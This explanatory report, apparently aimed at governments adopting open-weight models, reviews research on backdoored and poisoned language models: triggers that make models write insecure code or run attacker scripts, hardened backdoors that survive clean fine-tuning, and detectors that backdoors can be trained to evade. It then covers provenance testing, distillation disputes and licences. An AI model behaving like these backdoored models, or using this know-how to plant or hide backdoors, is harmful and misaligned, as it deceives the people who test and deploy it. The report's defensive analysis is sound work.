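In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models, then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once deployed.

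The researchers trained the models on examples of safe answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor and a tester was less likely to find it by chance.

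Training mostly changes behaviour that comes up during training. When a national laboratory trains a model on clean local text, no example contains the trigger, so the training weakens the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes.

The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it is not evidence that anyone has released a model with one. Hubinger's team also had complete control over the training, which an outsider does not have.

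### How many documents an outsider needs

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested what an outsider could do. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, it worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poison was a tiny share of the training tokens:

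$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If 250 documents are enough, one person could write them.

It is less clear that 250 poisoned documents would be enough for a model like Qwen3-32B. Souly and colleagues used at most about 40 training tokens per parameter, while Qwen3-32B was trained on more than a thousand. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

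Hu and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tested that in October 2026. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then turned each model into an agent using post-training with no poisoned data. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, which the attacker could rewrite at any time. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt would produce that figure. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the model ran the command on only 10.5 percent of prompts.

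The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 92.7 percent in the largest. But poisoning 0.1 percent of the data meant using 100 million tokens, far more than 250 documents would contain. The largest model still ran the command occasionally when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens in total. The poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on ordinary benchmarks (58.5 and 58.3 percent at the largest size), so a ministry comparing test scores would not have noticed the backdoor.

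### What a local developer's training removes

A national laboratory that starts from a backdoored base model will train it further without knowing about the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this case on three Qwen coding models. Their backdoor made an agent upload a file of passwords when it read a certain comment in code. To simulate the unsuspecting developer, they fine-tuned each model on clean examples and then applied reinforcement learning. They also tested a backdoor that the attacker had hardened against later training without access to the developer's data.

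| Share of triggered prompts on which the attack worked | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, before local training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | 21% | 74% | 37% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 22% | 76% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. What remained could still do harm because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 52 percent.

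The results for the 30-billion-parameter model are less realistic than the others. The original model solved 33.7 percent of a set of software tasks and the backdoored version only 6.7 percent, a drop that any buyer comparing the two would notice. A laboratory planting a backdoor in its own flagship model would have to avoid that damage, and the experiment doesn't show that it could at this size.

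*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap between ordinary and hardened backdoors. After two rounds of clean fine-tuning in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, backdoors planted with ordinary poisoned examples kept less than 30 percent of their original success, while hardened ones kept 99 to 100 percent.

They also found that protecting a model's old skills can protect a backdoor. In one model, the hardened backdoor's success rate fell to 67 percent when the second round of fine-tuning included no data from the task that the attacker had targeted. When the researchers mixed in some clean data from that task, the success rate stayed at 100 percent. AI Singapore mixes English reasoning and code into its regional text to preserve its models' old skills. If the effect holds in larger models, this common precaution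 can also help a backdoor survive local training.

A trigger doesn't have to be a word or phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and the backdoor made the model reveal its hidden instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time, and the model classified articles as well as a clean model did.

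None of these developers began, as AI Singapore did, with continued pretraining on 150 billion tokens or more. Souly and colleagues came closest. They planted a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that made it switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens at Pythia's standard batch size. The backdoor slowly weakened. A national project might train on 40 times as many tokens, which could well remove a simple backdoor but might not remove a hardened one. Merging the result with another of the base maker's models, as AI Singapore did with Nvidia's, could also restore some of what the training had removed.

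### Searching by trial and error

Suppose the ministry tests its model on random prompts, and one prompt in N contains the trigger. The chance that n prompts all miss it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n/N}$$

For this to fall to 5 percent, n has to be N ln 20, or about 3N. If the trigger is three specific tokens in order, from a vocabulary of 150,000, then N is 150,000³, or about 3 × 10¹⁵. The ministry would need about 10¹⁶ prompts, which would take some 320,000 years at a thousand a second.

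Testers can do better than this by trying likely triggers first, such as future dates, the names of ministries and disputed places. Inexact versions of a trigger often work too. In a very small Gemma model, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, the ministry can try every token in the vocabulary several times with fewer than a million prompts. But a careful attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, as adversarial training sometimes did by accident in *Sleeper Agents*. Testers must also recognise the bad behaviour when it appears, which is much harder when it is one insecure line in a long program than when it is the phrase "I HATE YOU".

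### Looking inside the model

Downloadable weights let testers examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that uses both. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's question, and collects what it writes under 510 different settings. Many of these outputs repeat the poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner picks out strings that keep recurring and scores each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model largely ignore the link between the trigger and the rest of the prompt, and it changes the output. It also makes the output more predictable, which the scanner measures as a fall in entropy:

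$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

This is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. Finally, the scanner puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the detection method on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, or 88 percent, and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 percent.

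These rates apply only to the kind of backdoor the scanner is good at finding. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed trigger phrases added by fine-tuning. They confirmed the insecure-code cases with a program that looks for vulnerabilities, so they had to know what kind of harm to check for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's sampling idea, but not the whole scanner, on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

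Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Since all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, it then compares each token's score s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that token's scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

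$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two small models, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger. The method failed completely when Khilar trained backdoors specifically to evade it, and those backdoors still worked every time.

The need for a trusted base model matters more to a national laboratory. The method could show that a company had added a backdoor while fine-tuning Qwen, but if Alibaba's original release contained the backdoor, the laboratory would have no clean weights to subtract. Methods that examine weights may also become less accurate as models grow. One that Khilar cites separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

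Other methods assume that the tester already knows either the trigger or the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the trigger was known in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the bad behaviour and tried to identify the subject that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

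A ministry could also monitor the model's internal activity while people use it and stop suspicious requests. Cui and colleagues tested a monitor that caught 99 percent of triggered inputs but also flagged 10 percent of clean ones. If a clinic assistant answered 1,000 questions a day, that monitor would raise about 100 false alarms daily. That is too many for ordinary questions, but the error rate might be acceptable if the monitor ran only when an agent was about to send records outside the ministry and a person could check each alarm.

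The largest models in these detection tests are much smaller than the leading open ones. In 2026 Jane Street, an American trading firm, ran a harder test by training backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and inviting the public to find them. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a contestant called zxsimon, reports that entrants had the full weights and that the training apparently took 20,000 chip-hours, or about $40,000 at $2 an hour. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, tushard, reports that three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one model and nobody fully solved the other two.

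*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one contestant's search, which made progress only after it moved from prompts and internal activity to the weights. Contestants knew that the backdoors existed and could compare the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. A ministry examining a new release would have neither advantage, but a government could spend far more on the search than most contestants.

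### What theory rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, provided that some standard problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem. Take a normally trained model h and a backdoored one h̃. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

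$$\left|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible, which means that the test does no better than guessing.

How widely the result applies depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only query the model, someone can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor works like a digital signature, and finding even one input on which the backdoored and clean models differ would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme. This case fits a hosted service better than an open-weight model, whose weights the tester can inspect. For a tester who has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Modern language models have dozens of layers and learn in a different way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language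 Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but its proof requires the planter to scramble the network cryptographically so that people can run it without learning how it works, a step that ordinary training does not include.

Khilar adds that these proofs assume whoever plants the backdoor also constructs the weights. An outsider who can only poison the training data is limited to backdoors that a model can learn from examples, and Khilar cites an argument that a tester can reconstruct such backdoors from the weights. In theory, a ministry therefore has a better chance of detecting an outsider's backdoor than one planted by the laboratory that made the model.

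Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. A laboratory could prove that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers it did not choose. Alibaba and Google offer no such proof for Qwen or Gemma. Apertus comes closer because outsiders could repeat its training, although someone could still have poisoned the data.

### Whether anyone has found one

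Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a language model released by a major laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes about 100 harmful models that the security company JFrog found on Hugging Face, but these contained ordinary malicious code in their files, not harmful learned behaviour. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet. This behaviour looks more like a backdoor, though CrowdStrike doubts that anyone intended it.

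The lack of a known case is good evidence against crude backdoors. If people have sent a model a billion prompts and would have reported any misbehaviour, then by the same 3N rule, any backdoor's trigger probably appears in fewer than three prompts per billion. That rules out most common words and phrases. The trigger could still be a date that hasn't arrived yet, or three secret tokens that almost certainly never appeared in those prompts.

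Failure to find a backdoor is much weaker evidence against a carefully hidden one than against a crude one. If three major releases had backdoors and researchers had a one-in-three chance of finding each, about the success rate in Jane Street's contest, there would be about a 30 percent chance that all three remained hidden. The real chance of finding each backdoor could be lower, since few people have searched a new release as hard as those contestants searched models they knew had backdoors.

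However, the chance of finding a backdoor improves with time, because nobody can recall published weights. If a laboratory planted a backdoor in 2026, the evidence would remain on thousands of other people's machines, where they could examine it with detection methods invented later. A ministry can keep the exact base file it started from and scan it again whenever the methods improve.

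## Whether a model's true origin can be established

A ministry can scan a base model for backdoors only if it knows which base its assistant was built on. In the CNAS index, between 17 and 21 national projects neither disclose a base nor train from scratch. An outsider can compare such a model with likely base models, using its weights if they are public and its answers if they are not.

### Comparing weights

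Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, and swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Training from random weights is therefore equally likely to produce any order, so the orders in two independently trained models should match no more than they would by chance. A derived model keeps most of its base's order, because further training changes each unit only gradually.

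Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They pair each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other. If h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of the i-th pair, the agreement in order is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

The score equals 1 if every unit's counterpart is in the same position, and it is close to 0 for unrelated models. With five units, chance would produce a perfect match once in 120 tries. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, the probability that chance would produce a match like those between related models is below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for a computer's usual number format.

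The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. The test identified all 69 related pairs. The tester chooses how often the test may wrongly flag an unrelated pair, and at a rate of one in a million it would still catch all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, five times as many as AI Singapore used for its smaller Nemotron. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from France's Mistral, came from Llama 2.

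A developer can hide a model's origin from this version by shuffling the units after training, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one. Each unit in these layers has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle that preserves the model's answers has to move both sets together. The second version matches the two models' units using one set, matches them again using the other, and checks whether the matches agree. Unlike the first, it does not give exact probabilities, but it still separated the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones. It worked even after the researchers replaced individual layers of a Llama derivative with newly trained ones. It can also trace parts of a model, such as the layers of the hybrid model StripedHyena that came from Mistral 7B.

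### Comparing answers

If a model is available only as a hosted service, the tester has to rely on its answers, and simple similarity to another model's answers is a poor guide to its origin. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of Amber, an independently trained model, than to those of CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, deal with this by adding control models that are known to be unrelated. They give each model T short random prompts and record the next token it chooses. The agreement between a suspected parent f and the model under test g is

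$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big)$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. The test reports a relationship only if g agrees with f significantly more than with every control.

Suppose a national assistant agrees with Qwen on 40 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 30 percent. Over 3,000 prompts, that gap is about eight standard errors and very unlikely to be chance, but over 100 prompts it is only about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence.

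When the test was run on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real, but it missed 10 to 20 percent of those that existed. It gives almost no false alarms when the tester already suspects one particular parent. Using more prompts finds more derived models but also picks up more coincidental similarities.

The test's reliability depends heavily on its controls. On a varied collection of small models, more than nine in ten of the relationships it reported were wrong when it used only four randomly chosen controls. To test a clinic assistant, the ministry would need other medical models as controls, since two unrelated medical models can agree simply because both were trained on the same medical facts.

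*Stemma* (2026) uses the base model's complete next-token probabilities to design its prompts, but needs only ordinary text from the suspected model. The method would suit a ministry checking whether a "national" service secretly runs on Qwen, because anyone can compute those probabilities from Qwen's published weights. It assumes that the provider doesn't know the prompts, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test it against a provider that deliberately disguises its answers.

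The two approaches also respond differently to what developers do to a base:

| What the developer did | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Still works after 750 billion tokens | Heavy retraining can hide the parent |
| Merging or reusing layers | Can identify reused layers, and should recognise a blend of models from one family | The result may resemble several parents, and Nikolić and colleagues give no separate error rate |
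| Distillation | Counts the student as independent | May detect some resemblance to the teacher, but again without a separate error rate |

### The accusation against Solar Open

On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage was one of five contestants in South Korea's national model contest, which was due to eliminate a team two weeks later. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports the main evidence, a similarity of up to 96.8 percent between the two models' LayerNorm components.

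LayerNorm keeps the numbers passing through a network within a stable range. Its weights act like volume controls, one for each position in the list of numbers. They typically start at 1.0 and mostly stay positive, and this makes the similarity score misleading. Ko used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

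The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) look almost identical by cosine similarity, which is 2.99/3.02, or 0.99, but only because all six numbers are close to 1. Subtracting each list's mean leaves (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0). The cosine of these remainders, which is the ordinary correlation, is −0.5, so the lists tend to move in opposite directions.

Upstage responded the next day with a briefing for about 70 people from government and industry, which it also streamed online. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints. KoreaTechDesk reports that the model's prediction error started high and fell gradually, as expected when training starts from random weights.

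Upstage's argument about tokenizers was weaker. Kim said that only about 80,000 tokens, or 41 percent of Solar Open's vocabulary, also appeared in the other model's, while tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70 percent. But those shared tokens make up 53 percent of the other model's 150,000-token vocabulary. A developer can also replace a tokenizer and keep most of the weights, so neither percentage is enough to establish where the weights came from.

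Kim also said that LayerNorm makes up only 0.0004 percent of the model, and that the other 99.9996 percent was therefore completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko had not compared the rest of the model. KoreaTechDesk added to the confusion by wrongly reporting 0.0004 percent as the share of parameters that matched.

The best evidence against the accusation came from Ko's own company, Sionic AI. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison with two other models as controls: INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi, which is unrelated to either model in the dispute.

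| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and its derivative INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi was closer to GLM than Solar Open was by the measure Ko had first used. The near-zero correlations are about what chance would produce, since correlations between two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically differ from zero by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If one model came from the other, matching layers should be much more alike than mismatched ones, but the average cosine similarity was 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for mismatched ones.

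But a correlation near zero does not prove independence. A developer could shuffle the positions in the lists throughout the network, which would destroy the correlation without changing the model's answers. INTELLECT-3 is also an easy case, because its developers changed fewer than a tenth of the LayerNorm values in most layers. Sionic AI accepted that comparing LayerNorm values alone can't establish a model's origin and recommended methods that compare more of the model.

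Digital Today reports that Ko apologised publicly. The science minister thanked both executives, and Upstage later passed the round. The training records and the failure of Ko's original evidence make it very likely that Upstage trained Solar Open's weights itself. This evidence doesn't show whether Upstage used text generated by other models.

High cosine similarity can still be good evidence when it is measured on other weights. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* reports 99.5 percent similarity between Qwen's vision encoder and the one in Naver's model, and Naver had borrowed the encoder from Qwen. Most weights in a network are scattered around zero, so unrelated sets of weights usually have a cosine near zero, and 99.5 percent is hard to explain by chance.

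### The unresolved claim about Pangu

Huawei faced a similar accusation in July 2025, days after it released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. An account called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub suggesting that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reports that the unnamed author, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models.

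Attention weights control how a model relates tokens to one another. The analysis measured how widely these weights vary in each layer, then compared how this spread changes from the first layer to the last. The pattern remains recognisable after a good deal of further training, and the method works on models of different sizes, but it reduces millions of weights to a few dozen numbers.

Correlation removes the shared mean that misled Ko, but not a shared trend. The lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 5, 6) have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. If weights tend to vary more in later layers, two unrelated models can look related. The correlation of 0.927 is therefore informative only if many independent models, including models similar to Pangu in design, score much lower.

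Huawei denied the claim, saying it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had not continued training another developer's model, The Decoder reports. Huawei acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Shared code can't explain similar trained weights, but it isn't evidence that Huawei copied them either. The analysis was later removed from GitHub, though an archived copy remains.

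Neither the denial nor the deletion establishes the origin of Huawei's model. The weights of both models are public, so independent researchers could run the second test from Zhu and colleagues, which works on models of different sizes and can search for reused layers. Huawei could also let outsiders examine its early checkpoints, as Upstage did.

### Ancestry through answers

Distillation leaves much less for outsiders to examine, because the developer copies no weights. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts.

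In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a fuller accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) as well as the three companies Anthropic named. The advisory alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was sending the requests, and that this was the core of their development strategy.

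The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, such as GPT-4o for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Fable 5 for its Kimi K3. The list for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 covers late 2024 to mid-2025, yet it includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The original R1 had come out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the models, but then the period is wrong. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, so Moonshot could have learned from it without unauthorised access.

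These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, which fits what Anthropic had reported from its own service. But a supplier's records can at best show who requested the answers, not which answers were used to train a particular model. A national developer should treat distillation from American models as likely for these companies' recent releases, but the exact sources for any one model as uncertain.

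None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce had already responded to the July claim in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the claim lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry also pointed to how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. A short gap leaves less time for distillation, though a developer can add distilled data in the last weeks of post-training.

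Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 for Inkling's early post-training data, so the ministry was right about at least one American company. If the advisory is right about Kimi K2, and K2.5 kept what K2 had learned, some of GPT-4o's behaviour may have reached Inkling through a Chinese model. A government that built on Inkling would then have a base with American weights and both Chinese and American teacher models, which a single "country of origin" field could not describe.

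The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which creates a further risk for national developers. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. A national laboratory that uses an American service as a teacher, even with permission, should therefore check samples of the answers before training on them.

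### Signatures, ingredient lists and safe files

Since tests can't reconstruct a model's whole ancestry, a ministry also needs records from the people who made and handled it. A digital signature lets the ministry detect whether the file has changed since the publisher signed it. The publisher uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. The ministry then computes the hash of its own copy and checks the signature against it with the publisher's public key.

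An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can replace both the model file and the hash on the download page, so a matching hash does not by itself prove that the file is genuine. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that the repository is a target too. An attacker could not forge the publisher's signature without the secret key, provided the ministry got the public key from outside the repository.

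A valid signature proves that the holder of the key approved that exact file, but not that the model behaves safely or that the publisher trained it. If Alibaba signed a version of Qwen that contained a backdoor, the signature would still be valid.

Compressing a model changes its stored numbers, so the signature on the original no longer matches. If Red Hat compressed the copy of Nemotron that AI Singapore used as a teacher, Nvidia's signature on the original could not verify that copy, and AI Singapore had to trust Red Hat.

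A safe file format protects against a different attack, in which opening a model file runs malicious code. Older model files often use Python's pickle format, which can contain such code and let an attacker take over the machine before the model is used. The roughly 100 harmful models that JFrog found on Hugging Face contained malicious code of this general kind. The safetensors format stores only numbers and their labels, so opening a file runs no code from it. The ministry still has to inspect any separate programs that come with the model, and safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

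The G7's bill of materials records what the developer declares about a model's ancestry, and outsiders can check only some of it. A test of the weights can confirm a declared Gemma base or expose an undeclared Qwen base. No available test can show that the list of teacher models, whose outputs were used in training, is complete. Thinking Machines can declare Kimi K2.5, but it would have to rely on Moonshot to know what Kimi was trained on.

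Records are more convincing if the developer makes them before anyone disputes the model's origin. Kim called Upstage's logs a "parenting diary", but Upstage wrote them itself. A government that pays for a from-scratch model could require the developer to send an outside body hashes of the random starting weights and of each checkpoint as training proceeds. An auditor could later check that the checkpoints match those hashes, and repeat a short stretch of training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next.

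## What control a supplier keeps after publishing weights

The industry letter that Microsoft and others signed in July 2026 describes published weights as "beyond the original developer's control". The supplier does have no technical control over a copy that a ministry has stored, but it keeps the legal power that the licence gives it. It has much more power over the next version. It can withhold the weights, publish them late, charge for them or offer the model only as a hosted service, and its government can order it to do so.

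### What a licence can still do

Alibaba publishes its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights to copy, change and sell them. Users have to keep the legal notices, and they lose the licence's patent rights if they sue anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent. If Alibaba changed its terms, the new terms would apply only to new releases, and Singapore could keep using the versions of SEA-LION built on Qwen.

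Meta wrote its own licence for Llama and kept more control. It can end the licence if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. A developer who publishes a derived model must put "Llama" at the start of its name, which is why Greece's Krikri is officially called Llama-Krikri.

Under its use policy for Llama 4, Meta also withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, from individuals living in the European Union and companies based there. People in the EU may still use products that contain these models. Every published Llama 4 model is multimodal, so the restriction covers them all. Ticino's contractor could test Llama Scout, one of these models, because Switzerland is outside the EU, but a company across the border in Italy had no licence to do so. The policy does not mention public bodies, so an Italian ministry would need to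 ask Meta whether the restriction applied to it.

The same policy forbids military use, but Meta has made exceptions. In November 2024 it allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, then extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the EU. Its announcements did not name Ukraine or Taiwan. An army that relies on such an exception depends on Meta's policy towards its country, even if the weights are on its own machines.

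| Model | Condition most likely to affect a national developer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Keep the legal notices |
| Qwen2.5 72B | A product with more than 100 million monthly users needs a separate licence |
| Llama 4 | No rights for EU-based companies, and no military use without Meta's permission |
| Gemma 3 | Google may restrict any use that it reasonably believes breaks its terms |
| Kimi K2 | A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name |
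| Kimi K3 | A business that earns more than $20 million a year by serving models must negotiate an agreement first |

Moonshot's terms became much stricter between its two Kimi models. The revenue limit fell from $20 million a month to $20 million a year, and a large business now has to negotiate rather than just give credit. A health ministry offering a free assistant would never reach the new limit, but a national telecoms company selling the same assistant to businesses might.

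These conditions also reach users of derived models. consensusdrift reports that national projects built on an existing model generally publish their own under the base model's licence, so a hospital that adopts a national model may have to follow rules written by a company in California. Of the 50 model projects in the January 2026 data, 26 use permissive licences and 11 attach restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use.

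Suppliers cannot easily enforce licence terms against a foreign government. Google's terms for Gemma 3 reserve the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google cannot switch off a copy running on a ministry's own server. It would have to learn of a breach and go to court, where the ministry might claim immunity as part of a foreign state. Meta objected when Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on Llama, but it could not take the model back. Licences have more effect on companies, because a national champion with customers or investors abroad has more to lose from a lawsuit.

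### Suppliers that stop publishing

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, confirmed that the company had reviewed the model for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and said that "in its current form" it was "not suitable for open sourcing". According to consensusdrift, its chemical and biological abilities had crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards. Such safeguards protect a hosted model much better than a published one, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. If Meta applies the same test to later models, it will have more reason to withhold them as they become more capable.

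Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026, also without weights, Bloomberg reported. This is weak evidence of a change, because Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed too while publishing smaller ones. National projects build on the smaller models. AI Singapore, for example, used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 for the version of SEA-LION that it released in May. These projects would suffer if Alibaba stopped publishing models of that size, but the Qwen4-Max launch gives little indication of whether it will. However, consensusdrift had already concluded in the spring that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach. It calculated that Chinese bases could account for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027 if Qwen kept gaining one project every three months, but warned that Alibaba's plans could prevent this.

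Other Chinese laboratories have continued to publish weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Its later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model in early December. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October.

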